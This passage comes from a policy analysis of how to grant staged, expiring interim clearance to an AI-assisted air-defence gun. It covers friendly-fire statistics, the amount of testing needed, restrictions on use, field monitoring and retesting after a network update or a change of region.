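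Air defence crews have shot down their own side's aircraft during drone and missile attacks. In December 2024 the American cruiser Gettysburg mistook a returning Navy jet for a threat and shot it down over the Red Sea. The Navy's inquiry blamed, among other things, too little joint training between the cruiser and the carrier group (Mishra, 2025, *US Navy releases reports on operational mishaps involving USS Truman*). *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) also describes a pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in one night of Iranian attacks (Ryan, *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*).

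These cases do not give a monthly rate for the gun, but they show that *r* can be well above zero even with trained crews. All eight aviators survived by ejecting. Most helicopters have no ejection seats, so counting everyone aboard is reasonable.

### How much testing the break-even needs

The limit on *r* also determines how many trials testers need. At 30 friendly encounters a day, the base has about 900 a month. If the gun fires alone, a one in three monthly chance of a shootdown corresponds to one wrong label in about 2,200 encounters. By the zero-failure rule, testers need about 6,650 encounters without a wrong label to rule out a worse rate with 95 per cent confidence, which takes more than seven months at this base.

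Now suppose the crew loads the gun only during a drone alert, and the control tower keeps helicopters away until the alert ends. Perhaps 30 friendly aircraft a month still stray into range because of emergencies or mistakes. The gun is then allowed to mislabel about one in 74 of them, and testers need only about 220 encounters without a mislabelling to show that it meets this limit. That takes about eight days at the normal pace of traffic. The restriction reduces the evidence needed by the same factor as the danger, provided the tests resemble the flights that remain, such as a damaged helicopter returning from an unexpected direction.

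### What the sum leaves out

The benefit is usually less certain than the formula suggests. The gun's maker may estimate *e* from tests against drones that fly straight and do not hide. The base may already have a jammer that would stop some of the same drones, so the gun's benefit comes only from stopping the others. If attackers go elsewhere, as the smugglers on the Rio Grande may have done, some of the deaths prevented at this base will happen at another.

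The benefit also fades as the enemy adapts. Suppose the gun prevents half of the deaths in its first month and this share halves every month afterwards, while *r* stays at one in five. In the first month the gun saves 2 lives and causes 1.2 deaths. In the second month it saves 1 life and still causes 1.2 deaths. The commander was right to field the gun, but a single calculation at the start would not show that keeping it unchanged after the first month would be wrong.

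The formula counts all deaths equally, but not everyone at risk agreed to the danger. Troops on the base benefit from the gun, while the passengers of a medical helicopter or a family under the stray rounds get little or nothing from it and usually have no say. One can argue that a government at war imposes many such risks and has to weigh them all. A reasonable compromise is a separate, much stricter limit for civilians that applies no matter how many lives the gun saves on the base.

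The formula's most important omission is restrictions that reduce the danger while giving up little of the benefit. It compares fielding the gun with not fielding it, but the commander can also field a gun that fires only with an operator's approval, in daylight, away from the town and when no helicopters are in the air. If those rules keep 90 per cent of the benefit and remove 95 per cent of the danger, fielding the gun without them is a mistake even when the original calculation comes out in its favour. The commander should also count any harm the restrictions cause against them. For example, grounding helicopters during alerts may delay the evacuation of wounded soldiers.

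### A procedure for interim clearance

The following procedure is a proposal with no official standing. It starts with a short list of tests that nobody may skip, however urgent the need. The best candidates are tests of whatever the restrictions depend on.

| Test that nobody may skip | Why |
|---|---|
| The gun stays in its selected mode and stops on command | Every other restriction relies on it |
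| The gun cannot fire towards the tower, the town or the flight line | It limits the harm from a wrong label |
| The network and its safeguards run on recordings of the base's own aircraft | A type missing from the training data may fail every time |
| With the gun unloaded, the network labels 299 passing friendly aircraft correctly | It rules out a failure rate of 1 in 100, in about 10 days |
| Operators face wrong labels without warning | Mode A relies on their noticing |

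If testers run these tests side by side, they might finish in two weeks. The legal review can run at the same time, but lawyers need the test results to finish it.

The official then writes the conditions of use. For the gun, these might allow only mode A, in daylight, against one target at a time, and require that the gun be loaded only during alerts and that the tower keep helicopters away.

The programme also lists every unfinished task. If index 1 tasks are unfinished, the software's risk is recorded as High and needs the usual approval at that level. Even when the need is urgent, the file should not list unfinished tasks as complete. The same page can state the risk of inaction, with the official's values for *e*, *L*, *r* and *k*. To guard against optimism, the official should use the low end of the estimate for the benefit and the high end for the danger, and someone outside the programme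 should supply at least one of these estimates.

The interim clearance needs an expiry date, after which the crew must unload the gun unless an official renews the clearance. Each renewal should require evidence that the programme has finished some of the missing tasks, and a third renewal could need a more senior official's approval. Without these rules, a commander with a working gun and a busy staff has little reason to complete the paperwork, and the interim clearance becomes permanent.

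Use can then widen in stages:

| Stage | What the gun may do | Evidence needed for the next stage | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mode A, by day, with helicopters kept away | 299 more friendly encounters without a wrong label; a check of every alert against a second radar | 30 days |
| 2 | Mode A, by day and night | 2,995 clean friendly encounters across all guns of the type, with enough at night; red-team flights | 60 days |
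| 3 | Mode B, only in a mass attack and with helicopters kept away | All the work that index 1 requires | 90 days |
| 4 | Modes and conditions named in an ordinary clearance | None | As the ordinary clearance states |

Mode C is left until the last stage because no person can correct the gun in that mode and testers have not finished analysing its main safeguards. A base that expects to be overrun might still ask for it sooner, and the official could agree for a single night, with every friendly aircraft on the ground.

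### Collecting field data

A system in service can produce evidence faster than a test range, but only if someone decides beforehand which data to keep. The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing requires testers to record unexpected results in the field and programmes to plan for monitoring. However, officials on three of the ten projects the GAO reviewed did not know whether anyone would do the monitoring.

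For each encounter, the gun's record should include the network's version, the sensor recording, the score, what the operator did, and what the aircraft actually was. The aircraft's true identity has to come from another source, such as the control tower's log. If operators approve whatever the network recommends, a record of their decisions will show no problems, no matter how inaccurate the labels are.

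Missed drones are harder to count, since the crew may notice only those that do damage. Comparing the gun's tracks with a second radar's after every alert would reveal some of the others. Drones that both sensors miss and that do no damage will go uncounted, so the gun's apparent success rate will tend to be too high.

Near misses are valuable because they are more common than accidents. An F-16 crashed over the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, and investigators were considering friendly fire, enemy fire and mechanical failure as possible causes. An unnamed American official said that friendly-fire near misses were common in the strait, according to IBTimes UK's *Intercepts Show Iranians Confused Over Who Downed US F-16* (2026). If so, the military could learn from each one that crews record, without losing an aircraft. Crews will report fewer near misses if they expect to lose the weapon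 or be punished, so the records should go to someone who does not command the crews.

The base should also decide in advance how many errors will make it stop using the gun. A gun at the one in three limit would put at least one wrong label on a friendly aircraft in a third of months, so a single error does not prove that the gun is worse than the official assumed. Two or more errors would occur in only about 6 per cent of months, and that should be enough reason to unload the gun. Even after a single error, engineers should look for the cause at once, because the gun may mislabel every similar aircraft, such as every helicopter with an external fuel tank.

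### When a clearance lapses

A clearance depends on evidence about a particular network, place and enemy, and some of that evidence can quickly go out of date. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires the services to monitor for changes that call for more testing, even in weapons that are exempt from senior review, but it does not specify how much to retest. A workable rule is to identify each claim in the assurance case that the change could invalidate and repeat the tests that support it.

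| Change | What lapses | What to retest | What still stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker retrains the network | Every claim about labels | Stored and new recordings; the safeguards, on the new network's mistakes | Code analysis of the safeguards; limits on where the gun can fire |
| The gun moves to a new region | Claims about local aircraft, weather and backgrounds; agreements with the tower | Friendly encounters with the gun unloaded; firing limits for the new site | Code analysis; proofs about the network |
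| The enemy adopts a new tactic | The claim that the gun stops drones, and the helicopter claim if the tactic affects sensors | Flights that imitate the tactic | Results against older drones |
| The maker changes the operator's display | Claims that operators catch errors | Unannounced trials with operators | Tests of the network alone |
| Someone adds a mode or a class of target | The clearance for that use | All the work that the index requires | Evidence for the old uses, if the new software cannot affect them |

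Retraining a network to update it can change its answers on images unrelated to the reason for the update. The Department of Defense notes that training can produce different models from the same data, so even a repeat run with no new images creates an untested network. Replaying 30,000 stored tracks at a tenth of a second each takes 50 minutes, so testers have no good reason to skip it. But the stored tracks become less useful as a test over time, because a maker that learns which ones its network got wrong can train the next version to pass them. Testers therefore need some new recordings for every update.

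The new network can also run silently on the guns while the old one keeps control. On 20 guns it would meet 2,995 friendly aircraft in five days. If it labels them all correctly, that is enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for the traffic at those bases. The maker could then release it at one base first and keep the old version ready to restore. The maker could therefore update a fleet of this size weekly, but a single gun would need 100 days to collect the same evidence.

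**New regions.** Moving the gun to a new region should put it back to stage 1 until it has encountered the local aircraft, even though the network is the same. The code analysis and proofs still apply, so the second base repeats only days of testing rather than months.

The crew may not need to switch the gun off when the enemy adopts a new tactic, because the gun may still stop older drones. Suppose that a disguise cuts the share of deaths the gun prevents from 0.5 to 0.1. The highest tolerable chance of a friendly shootdown then falls from one in three a month to one in 15. A gun with a one in 10 chance was worth its danger before the disguise appeared but no longer is, even though the gun itself has not changed. The commander can tighten the restrictions until the danger is low enough to justify the smaller benefit, while the red team flies the new disguise and the maker trains against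 it.
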